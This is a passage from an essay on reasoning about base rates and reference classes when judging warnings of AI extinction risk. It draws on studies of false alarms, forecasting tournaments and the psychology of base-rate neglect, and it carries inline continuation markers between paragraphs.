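Of these warnings, only the one about the Large Hadron Collider predicted the destruction of the world, and in that case the experts thought the machine was safe. A man in Hawaii who sued to stop it had a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, responded with a safety case that leading physicists endorsed. By contrast, some well-known AI researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, are worried about AI, and there is no comparable agreement that it is safe.

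None of these five alarms was a failed warning of extinction that a large share of the relevant specialists supported. They are therefore poor precedents for dismissing AI risk. But this doesn't show that warnings of this kind are reliable, because there have been hardly any. Nuclear war may be the only subject of such a warning besides AI, and that danger remains. The railway scare also shows that doctors can panic about a new machine despite their medical training.

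### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Something closer to a count comes from health and the environment. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist. They found 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", following up references, and interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compared each one with reviews by international scientific bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

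They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that it did not exist. Their verdicts break down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
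| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner count four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that false alarms are few and far between. That may be true of regulation, but the count doesn't measure how often warnings fail, because it excludes alarms that led to no regulation. For example, it leaves out the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, so the claim has to count as a failure when judging the record of people who issue warnings. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unsettled cases proved groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, more than half the list.

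The 28 real risks are more informative because most of the 88 cases came from a few authors who collect examples of overreaction. Any bias in their selection should favour false alarms, yet nearly a third of the dangers they dismissed were real, including acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. This is a good reason to check every entry on a list of failed prophecies before counting it. We can't use this proportion to estimate how often warnings of global catastrophe come true, since most of the 88 cases concern ordinary hazards such as food additives and pesticides, and ordinary hazards are common.

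In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 reviews some past cultural alarms. Critics warned that television would ruin people's ability to read, coffee shops would undermine the social order, machines would put textile workers out of work, and books would weaken memory. According to algon33, all of this happened. Revolutionaries did meet in coffee shops, and hardly anybody now recites epic poems from memory. The critics were wrong mainly about whether the changes were worth it, and algon33 thinks people who shared their values might still agree with them.

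The post helps correct the idea that doomers have always been wrong, but algon33 picked the cases, and someone else could pick as many in which the doomers were wrong. The predictions are also vague, which makes them easy to count as correct. If someone said that coffee shops would destroy society, a revolution that society survived does not prove them right. The decline of recitation also does not show that people who predict extinction are more reliable than their reputation suggests.

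### Why the record is hard to read

Even a complete list of past warnings would be misleading in some ways, most obviously because nobody survives to record a correct warning of human extinction. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each faced 20 dangers that someone called fatal. On half the planets, each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and on the other half, a 0.1% chance. About 61 of the 500 dangerous planets and 490 of the 500 safer ones would still have inhabitants. Historians on all of these surviving planets would report that all 20 warnings of extinction had been wrong.

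The historians therefore cannot tell which kind of planet they are on from their perfect record alone, because no living historian could have found anything else. They may still have reason to feel fairly safe, since 89% of the planets with survivors are safer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason this way from their own existence or treat their survival as something they were bound to observe. On the second view, the likelihood ratio of the perfect record is 1.

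This problem affects only part of the record. Most of the disasters in Mueller's examples, and the famines that CSIS mentions, would have left many survivors to record them, so we would know if warnings of disasters on that scale had often been right.

It is also hard to judge whether a warning was right if people acted on it. By 1999 programmers had spent more than a decade repairing software that stored years as two digits. The new year then passed with little disruption, and many people concluded that the warnings had been baseless. Some countries that did little to prepare also had few problems. The danger may have been exaggerated, or those countries may have had fewer old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

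The effect can be large. Suppose the river town receives 100 warnings about its levee, and 20 are correct, meaning the levee will fail if nobody repairs it. If the town acts on half of all warnings at random, and repairs always work, ten floods follow and the warners seem to be right 10% of the time. If the town gets better at recognizing correct warnings and acts on 80% of the correct ones, only four floods follow, and the warners seem to be right 4% of the time. The warners therefore look less accurate when the town responds to more of the correct warnings. A resident deciding whether to repair the levee needs the 20% figure, which doesn't appear in the flood records.

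Mueller's own account of the Cold War leaves him open to this reply, because he quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If fear of nuclear war helped produce that restraint, some of the predicted disasters didn't happen because people took the warnings seriously. A reader who ignores the next warning because those disasters didn't happen would be giving up part of what prevented them.

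But almost any failed prophet can claim that disaster was averted because people heeded the warning. The claim is believable when someone can test it. Before Y2K, programmers could set a computer's clock forward to the last minute of 1999 and see whether anything broke, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without the warnings. The claim also doesn't work for Morgenthau, who had said that nothing could be done.

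Finally, people collect failures because they are memorable. Overpopulation appears in Palladium's list and in CSIS's, and the editors who grouped Jacob Coxon with Paul Ehrlich had it in mind too. Someone who reads all three may mistake one repeated failure for additional evidence. People who collect warnings that proved right are selective too. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, contained only cases in which people ignored a warning and suffered for it. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

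A fair count would start with a rule for which warnings to include, set before anyone looks up the outcomes. For example, a researcher might take every prediction of a global catastrophe in certain newspapers over fifty years, note its date and stated probability, and record whether anybody acted on it. Without a procedure like this, any estimate of how often warners are right is based on impressions.

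### Whose record?

Counting past warnings still requires deciding which ones to include. The largest group is everyone who has ever prophesied doom. It has so many members that its failure rate is hardly in doubt, at least for predictions of the end of the world. However, most of these prophets relied on scripture or revelation, so their failures are weak evidence about a technical argument.

Specialists who warn about their own field are a more natural comparison, and the swine flu case shows how they can go wrong. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford called in the country's leading experts, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole population. The epidemic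 never came, but about 40 million Americans had the injection before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. By then 107 cases of the disease had been reported, including six deaths.

The experts had relied on a base rate, how often new strains cause epidemics, that came from only a handful of cases. Their unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. A member of the advisory committee had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea, and many of the scientists who met Ford felt that he had already decided. Even so, Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even with hindsight, that vaccination was the wrong decision, given what an epidemic might have done. The experts were wrong if they predicted an epidemic, but perhaps not if they said that one was likely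 enough to act on.

AI researchers are the specialists whose record matters most here, but their opinions alone don't show how accurate their forecasts have been. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, warns that experts often forecast poorly, and that its respondents disagreed so widely on many questions that only a limited number of them can be close to the truth. Answers can also depend heavily on wording. In an experiment the survey cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other improbable events.

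These people were not AI researchers, who may have firmer views. The survey defends its results on the grounds that the average of many noisy predictions has been fairly accurate in other fields, and that researchers are well placed to contribute to a collective guess. It recommends combining their forecasts with evidence such as trends in hardware and AI capabilities.

Some specialists' forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament had known answers by the middle of 2025. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On average, specialists had given a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. One of these results was a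 gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which specialists had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

These figures make it hard to dismiss AI specialists as people who always exaggerate what AI will do. The specialists were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters, and also less wrong about AI progress. But they weren't better at forecasting technology in general, since they overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Also, underestimating how well AI would score in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the chance of extinction.

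The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. "The doomers will be wrong again" is a similar rule. It scores well every year until a catastrophe happens, so its good score is no evidence that it could predict one.

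Jensen Huang's remark about the horrible record of AI doomers concerns only warnings about AI, so the test is how many of those have already failed. Few of the usual examples count as failures. People still cite OpenAI's delayed release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 as a false alarm, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse rather than extinction. A proposal to regulate AI systems above a certain size does not predict that every such system will be disastrous, although it is fair to criticize campaigners who set the threshold too low. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

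### One person's forecasts

The narrowest class is a single person's earlier predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel compiled six examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and regards two of them as clear failures. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would probably arrive by 2010. Two years later, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement finding the key insights for an AI that could rewrite itself and rapidly become more capable. Since then, AI has advanced largely through huge amounts of data and computing power.

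These failures resemble Yudkowsky's present warning much more than Ehrlich's failures do. In the nanotechnology prediction, Yudkowsky also warned that a new technology would soon kill everyone by default. Garfinkel allows that it might be unfair to hold an essay Yudkowsky wrote at 20 against him now, but thinks the essay is informative because it resembles the present warning.

He also says that he cherry-picked his examples, which makes them much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose dramatic predictions come true 70% of the time, or an overconfident one, whose dramatic predictions come true 20% of the time. If the reader picks two predictions at random and both have failed, the probability that he is overconfident rises from 50% to 88%. But if someone searched through ten predictions for two failures, they would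 find them 85% of the time with a good forecaster and almost always with an overconfident one, so the probability would rise only to 54%.

A commenter under the post objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. Many people have no embarrassing predictions because they never made a bold one. On this view, readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, perhaps by treating his 90% as 45%, but still give his general outlook a lot of weight, because few people can identify an important new problem. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities, which people need once they agree that a risk deserves attention, so they can tell whether it is 5% or 99%.

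Another participant explained why the probability of AI catastrophe matters. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, that work makes a difference in more than half of cases. Someone dividing money between the two problems therefore needs to assess Yudkowsky's probabilities, even if they admire his originality.

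Both sides of this exchange address how much weight to give Yudkowsky's word. Garfinkel recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and notes that many other experts are worried too. A poor personal record therefore matters most for readers who accept a probability because Yudkowsky gave it. It matters much less for someone persuaded by Hinton, unless Hinton's case depends on Yudkowsky's judgement at some point.

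### Is there a suitable reference class at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for the right reference class. They contrast the problem with car insurance, where an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate does not depend much on exactly which drivers it uses. They argue that there are no comparable cases for extinction caused by AI. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

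Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and that extinction by AI differs from other events in degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro had no exact precedent but could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far more unusual than that. There is also no theory to take the place of past cases, whereas astronomers can work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones.

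A forecaster's past success on other subjects is no reason to trust their forecast of AI risk either. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe it. Skill at forecasting rare events is also almost impossible to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

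This argument is as much a problem for people who warn about AI as for those who answer them with history. Evan Hubinger's 10% is not a measurement, and a politician who wants to restrict AI because of it can't point to a record of similar estimates that proved accurate. But failed forecasts about population growth don't obviously discredit forecasts about AI either, if success at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to forecasting aliens. The superforecasters' 0.38% is no better founded than the specialists' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, but that doesn't show that the risk is small.

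Their argument weakens the base rate of events more than the base rate about warners. A famine and a rogue AI have little in common, but the people who predict them may all be drawn to dramatic conclusions, in which case old false alarms would be evidence about new warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect something similar with AI. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting it. These are reasons to discount the estimates even without counting past failed predictions. But many of the people who know most about AI earn their living by building it, which is a reason to think their estimates may be too low. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

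Hans Reichenbach, who introduced screening off, also proposed using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. For AI, narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases for reliable statistics. If 300 independent warnings of some kind have all failed, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such warnings come true. With 30 failures the limit is about 10%, and with two it is 78%. The broad class of prophets supports a low figure, but that figure may have little to do with machine learning. The narrow class, extinction warnings with strong support among specialists, may contain only nuclear war and AI, and neither has been settled. Moving to the narrow class therefore removes most of the evidence that the AI warning is probably wrong, but it gives no reason to think the warning is probably right.

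## How people combine case evidence with base rates, and when discounting is still justified

A reader who has chosen a class of past warnings to compare with, however thin its record, still has to combine that record with their own judgment of the argument. Psychologists have found that people make opposite mistakes in this kind of reasoning. Sometimes they nearly ignore a statistic about a group once they hear about one of its members, and sometimes they keep using the statistic after facts about that member have made it irrelevant.

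### Neglect and intrusion

Base rate neglect is the better-known mistake. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some people that 70% of a group were engineers and the rest lawyers, and told others that 30% were engineers. Participants gave the right percentages when they had to estimate the chance that someone in the group was an engineer without any description of the person. They then read about Dick, an able, married man of thirty whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to reveal nothing about his profession, so the right answers were still 70% and 30%, but the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

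The sketch had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should have left the odds unchanged, but participants let it replace them. A reader absorbed in a fluent, obviously sincere warning may likewise forget how many fluent, sincere people have been wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that researchers had exaggerated this mistake, since people nearly always give base rates some weight. On his reading, the usual error is giving them too little weight, and how much they get depends on how the experimenter presents the problem.

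Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji studied the opposite mistake, which they call base rate intrusion, in experiments with 5,138 participants that they published in 2017. In one scenario, most doctors are men, most nurses are women, and a charity decides whom to invite to an event solely by profession. Doctors are likely to get an invitation and nurses are not. The scenario has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chain:

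gender → profession → invitation

Someone who knows only that a person is a man should think him more likely than a woman to be invited, because he is more likely to be a doctor. Once they know his profession, his gender adds no information, so a male nurse and a female nurse are equally likely to be invited.

Participants in the first experiment rated candidates' chances of an invitation on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). They gave male nurses 3.70 and female nurses 5.58, while they gave male doctors 6.18 and female doctors 4.36.

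Even misuse of the statistic doesn't easily explain these ratings. Men get more of the invitations in this scenario, so anyone who wrongly counted gender as well as profession should have favoured the male nurse. Participants also rated female nurses above female doctors, although the charity prefers doctors. They seem to have judged how typical each person was rather than how likely the charity was to invite them. The pattern held when the researchers added a comprehension check.

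The mistake disappeared only when the researchers made three changes together. They stopped telling participants that the charity would invite more men than women, and stopped mentioning which gender was typical of each profession. They also described the people as distinct individuals, so that participants could not confuse the known facts with what they had to judge. The ratings for male and female nurses were then 4.46 and 4.61, too close to tell apart.

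A similar scenario about spoons had a different result. Participants read that a factory keeps or discards spoons based only on whether they are intact, yet they rated a broken metal spoon more likely to be kept than a broken plastic one (4.91 against 3.73). The three changes did not remove this difference. Perhaps participants didn't believe that only breakage mattered, since metal is worth more than plastic. If so, their ratings were reasonable given what they believed.

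Someone who has run the proof checker on OpenAI's theorem and still doubts it because the company once withdrew other manuscripts is making the intrusion error. A reader of an AI risk argument is seldom in that position, because the warner's habits may also have affected parts of the text that the reader hasn't checked. The experimenters could rule out this kind of problem by stipulating that gender affected invitations only through profession. Their remedy is still worth copying, because people who meet Jacob Coxon's warning in an editorial about Paul Ehrlich and Greta Thunberg get the group first and the individual second, the order that misled Cao's participants.

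### How much a group statistic adds

In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) measured how much accuracy people gain from a group statistic when their evidence about the individual is real but unclear. They recruited 241 people online for 75 rounds of guessing. In each round, a computer drew an imaginary person from an orange group, whose scores averaged 60, or a green group, whose scores averaged 40. Scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 10. Participants saw the person's score for a quarter of a second, shown as the number of black dots in a grid of 100. They then guessed the score, earned more for accurate guesses, and saw the right answer.

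People couldn't count the dots in a quarter of a second, so their best strategy was to move each guess a little under halfway from what they seemed to see towards the group's average. An ideal guesser would therefore rate an orange person about 9 points above a green person with the same number of dots. This would look unfair to the green person, but it would be the most accurate way to guess from such an unreliable glance.

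In the second half of the session, the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) was about 71 for participants who never learned the group and about 59 for those who learned it before they saw the dots. The typical miss was therefore 7.7 points instead of 8.4, an improvement that was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). *Discrimination Without Reason* (2022), an earlier version of the paper by Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, reports errors of 78 and 63 over all 75 rounds. A statistical correction for the participants' mistakes would have reduced the 63 to 44, so the group statistic could have improved their estimates much more than it did.

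Participants made two mistakes. They moved their guesses only 16 to 20% of the way towards the group's average, so they trusted their glance too much. Knowing the group also distorted what they saw, by about two dots too many when they expected a high score and about two too few when they expected a low one.

Another set of participants saw the dots first and learned the group three seconds later. With practice, their distortion almost disappeared, and they were no less accurate. The gap between their guesses for orange and green people with the same number of dots was about 4 points, compared with 7 for those who learned the group first. Both gaps are smaller than the ideal 9, and seeing the dots first did not reduce the neglect.

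*Discrimination Without Reason* lists evaluating intellectual arguments among the real situations that resemble this task. If the resemblance holds, readers should write down their verdict on an argument before looking up its author's record, then deliberately adjust it, probably by more than feels natural. That supports Yudkowsky's rule of discussing the idea before its author. But judging dots after a quarter-second glance is very different from judging an argument after a week with a book. The participants also knew both group averages exactly and received 75 corrections, while readers of AI warnings have no agreed average and have received no corrections about extinction.

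### Clinical and actuarial prediction

The strongest evidence for trusting statistics over impressions comes from research that the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous. He compared two ways of predicting whether, for example, a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, a professional studies the case and combines the information by judgement, while actuarial prediction uses a formula or table built from past outcomes. For his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl could find about 20 comparisons of the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula was at least as accurate as the professionals.

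William Grove and colleagues meta-analyzed 136 such studies in 2000. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the professionals. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas clearly won in 33 to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

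The psychologist Gordon Allport rejected using group statistics to predict what an individual will do. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Someone who knew all the causes in his life, Allport said, could predict his future with certainty. That may be true, but nobody knows all the causes. Someone forced to play one round of Russian roulette should choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five, even though a person who could see into the chambers would know the outcome of either.

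Meehl's research is easy to misapply to doomsayers, because it is about how to combine information and does not show that information about the individual case is worthless. In one early study, a formula predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy far better than the psychiatric staff did, but many of the "facts" that went into it were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their everyday work. So the professionals made useful observations, even though they were poor at combining them.

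Someone who followed this example with AI would combine their verdict on the argument with the track record of past doomsayers, using a rule chosen beforehand, such as Bayes' rule. The doomsayers' failure rate alone is a formula with one variable. The formulas that beat psychiatrists and parole boards usually had several, and researchers had tested them on cases with known outcomes.

The AI debate lacks those outcomes. A parole board can learn within a few years which prisoners reoffended, and after several hundred cases a statistician can work out how much weight each fact deserves. Nobody can do this for warnings of human extinction. Meehl's findings give readers good reason to distrust how they weigh evidence, but they don't show how much weight each piece of evidence should get.

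### Is the argument a broken leg?

Meehl also described a case in which everyone should abandon the formula. A sociologist has an equation that gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation leaves out broken legs only because they are rare and none occurred among the 750 people in the sociologist's data. The sociologist can still use the report with confidence, because broken legs belong to a large class of injuries that stop people from moving about, and going to the cinema belongs to a large class of activities that require moving about.

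People who say that AI is unlike every earlier scare are in effect reporting a broken leg, a fact that the past data did not cover but that makes the outcome of a case clear. They are right that the existing records contain no machines that can outthink people. But most failed warnings also featured something new. When Hans Morgenthau predicted nuclear war, no earlier generation had lived with thousands of nuclear warheads. Since novelty is common among the failures, it can't make the outcome clear in the way a broken leg does.

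The broken-leg comparison depends mostly on which larger class advanced AI belongs to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who defends the case for AI risk, compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent species wants. If advanced AI belongs with more intelligent rival species, past false alarms about food supplies and wars matter little. Critics reply that evolution shaped humans to compete for resources, whereas engineers build and train AI systems and can change them. Nobody disputes that a broken leg is an injury, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI belongs with rival species.

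To lower the professor's chance from 90% to 1%, the broken leg needs a likelihood ratio of about 1/900. To raise a warning from a 2% base rate to 90%, an argument needs a ratio of about 440. Hardly any reader can honestly claim a ratio that high for an argument with several disputed premises. But a much weaker argument can still matter. A ratio of 5.4 would raise the same warning from 2% to 10%, and many people would want governments to act on a 10% chance of extinction.

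Professionals who can overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions to it. In a study of brain damage by the psychologists Leli and Filskov, a formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians working from the same test results classified 58% correctly, and 75% when they could also see the formula's conclusions, so they would have done better to copy the formula every time. This is a reason for caution among readers who feel sure that they have found an exception, but it isn't decisive, because the clinicians had no facts beyond those the formula used, while someone who has read an argument knows a great deal that a failure rate leaves out.

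### When a discount survives reading

These findings, together with the earlier arguments, suggest when it is reasonable to go on discounting a warning after reading the case for it.

Discounting an argument because of past doomsayers' track record is justified only if the reader is fallible, because the discount makes up for mistakes the reader may have missed. In the model of sound and unsound arguments, only a perfect reader needs no discount.

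The class should also reflect how people produce their arguments, not just what they conclude. A record sorted by conclusion mostly measures how rare the predicted event is. In the river town, a preacher who predicts a flood every year is right 5% of the time, and a levee company that predicts a dry year every year is right 95% of the time. Neither prediction is evidence about this year, because each speaker makes the same one whatever the conditions. The preacher's record is therefore no reason to put the risk below 5%.

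"Writers who extend a single trend into the future" is a better reference class than "people who predict disaster". It includes Ehrlich and also anyone who infers that AI will stay safe because it has been safe so far. If a label would no longer fit an author who used the same method but reached the opposite conclusion, it groups authors by conclusion, not method.

Readers may also choose a reference class by how much its members resemble them. In *Information Resonance*, Malmendier, Oprea and Veldkamp (2026) found that people follow advice from strangers much more often if the strangers share their characteristics. This held for politics, demographics and even superficial preferences, although the experiment left little room for similar advisers to give better advice. A reader who distrusts "Silicon Valley types" or "activists" should therefore check that the distrust is based on the group's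 track record.

Several defensible reference classes may remain, with different track records. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a comment on Koehler's review, Levi (1996) criticised Koehler for paying too little attention to the difference between being permitted and being required to equate a probability with a base rate. He added that a probability judgement can be indeterminate. A reader torn between a class with a 2% record and one with a 20% record can do the calculation for each. If being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 3, the results are about 6% and 43%. This range is uncomfortably wide, but it describes the reader's position better than either number alone.

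Counting the same track record twice is also a mistake. Suppose a resident of the river town starts from a class of warnings that come true 2% of the time, then reads a memo with a likelihood ratio of 8 for warnings of that class. The probability rises to 14%. If the resident then cuts the odds to a quarter because such people are usually wrong, it falls to about 4%. But the 2% starting point already accounted for how often they are wrong. This double counting can be hard to notice. For example, the feeling that human extinction is an absurd idea may itself come from years of hearing about false alarms. If so, a reader who trusts the feeling and then cites the false alarms has counted them twice.

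Reassuring claims should be checked against their track record too, though the right discount may differ. Someone who discounts warnings from Anthropic's frightened staff because warnings sell products should also ask how often companies have wrongly called their own products safe, as makers of cigarettes and leaded petrol did for decades. The answer might still favour the reassurers, since most products are fairly safe, but a critic who has checked only one side's record cannot know which side deserves the larger discount.

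Finally, readers should discount an argument less once it has passed checks, particularly checks for the faults most common in arguments of its kind. Suppose that of 100 such arguments, two are sound, 70 leave out well-known counterevidence, 20 misreport their sources, and eight contain a subtle mistake in reasoning. A new argument of this kind starts with a 2% chance of being sound. If a reader searches for missing counterevidence, looks up every source and finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 20%, because only the two sound arguments and the eight with subtle mistakes could have passed. If these checks catch only nine out of ten of the faults they look for, the chance rises to about 11%.

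Checking an argument for the mistakes that past warnings made is a more practical way to reduce the discount than trying to become a better judge of arguments in general. But it requires knowing why those warnings failed, because a reader can't learn what to look for from a count of failures alone. If no possible check would reduce someone's discount, the discount no longer depends on evidence about mistakes.

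### A layperson, a researcher and a legislator

A layperson who has spent a weekend reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may misjudge its technical premises and should rely on informed estimates, such as those from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The forecasters already knew that predictions of doom are usually wrong, so the layperson shouldn't lower their estimates for that reason. They also had months to consider arguments like those in the book, so finding it convincing isn't a good reason to raise the estimates much. A better reason to adjust them is information the forecasters could not have had in 2022, such as how much faster AI would advance than they expected.

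A machine learning researcher can assess part of the argument better than a layperson can. Experiments can provide evidence about the premise that training does not reliably give machines the aims their developers intend. A researcher who has run such experiments, and whose colleagues have looked for flaws in them, has little reason to rely on the track record of past doomsayers when judging that premise. But the same researcher may know no more than a layperson about whether governments and companies will fail to stop a dangerous system. The researcher should therefore discount the first premise only slightly because of the track record, and the second premise more.

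This limits how far expertise can raise the probability of the whole argument. Suppose the researcher starts from 60% for each of the four premises, or about 13% for all four together. Becoming certain of the premise about training raises the total only to 22%. If the researcher instead finds that premise only 10% likely, the total falls to about 2%. An expert on one premise can therefore do much more to refute the argument than to establish it. A researcher who is nearly certain of catastrophe must be relying on premises outside machine learning, where that expertise doesn't protect them from ordinary mistakes.

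A legislator usually lacks the time to check any premise, but expert staff can divide the argument among specialists, ask critics and defenders for their best objections, and remove the authors' names before anyone rates the text. The legislator then depends more on the staff's judgement than on the warner's, so the staff's record becomes the one to examine. Unanimous advice can hide an alternative that nobody properly discussed, as the 1976 swine flu campaign showed. A legislator learns more from advisers who write down their estimates separately before they meet.

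The legislator also has to choose measures, and a discount can change the decision on some but not others. Suppose a flood would cost the river town £100 million. An inspection costs £100,000 and a new levee costs £5 million, and either would prevent half of all floods. The inspection is worth paying for if the chance of a flood is above 0.2%, and the levee is worth paying for if it is above 10%. A council that discounts an engineer's warning from 15% to 3% should drop the levee but still order the inspection. Critics who cite the doomers' record against every proposal, from reporting rules to a complete halt, overlook this difference.

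### How long to read and what to believe

A legislator's office has to decide which warnings to read before it can weigh their arguments. If 300 warnings arrive in a year and 2% of such warnings are right, about six deserve action, but the staff can't investigate all 300 thoroughly. They can sensibly start with the kinds of warnings that have most often been right.

But deciding not to read a warning provides no evidence about whether it is right. Unread warnings still have a 2% chance of being right on average, and an office that files them all as false will reject about six correct ones. The office also has to weigh the low rate against the stakes. A 2% chance that a levee will fail deserves more of an engineer's time than a 50% chance that the town hall will run out of parking spaces. An office can protect itself against an outdated record by reading a few randomly chosen warnings each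 year from the classes that have been right least often.

Not having time to read every such warning is a good reason for the staff to leave a report unopened, but it is no reason to disbelieve one they have spent a month studying. After that month, the track record of similar warnings can still affect their estimate, but only as evidence of faults they might have missed.
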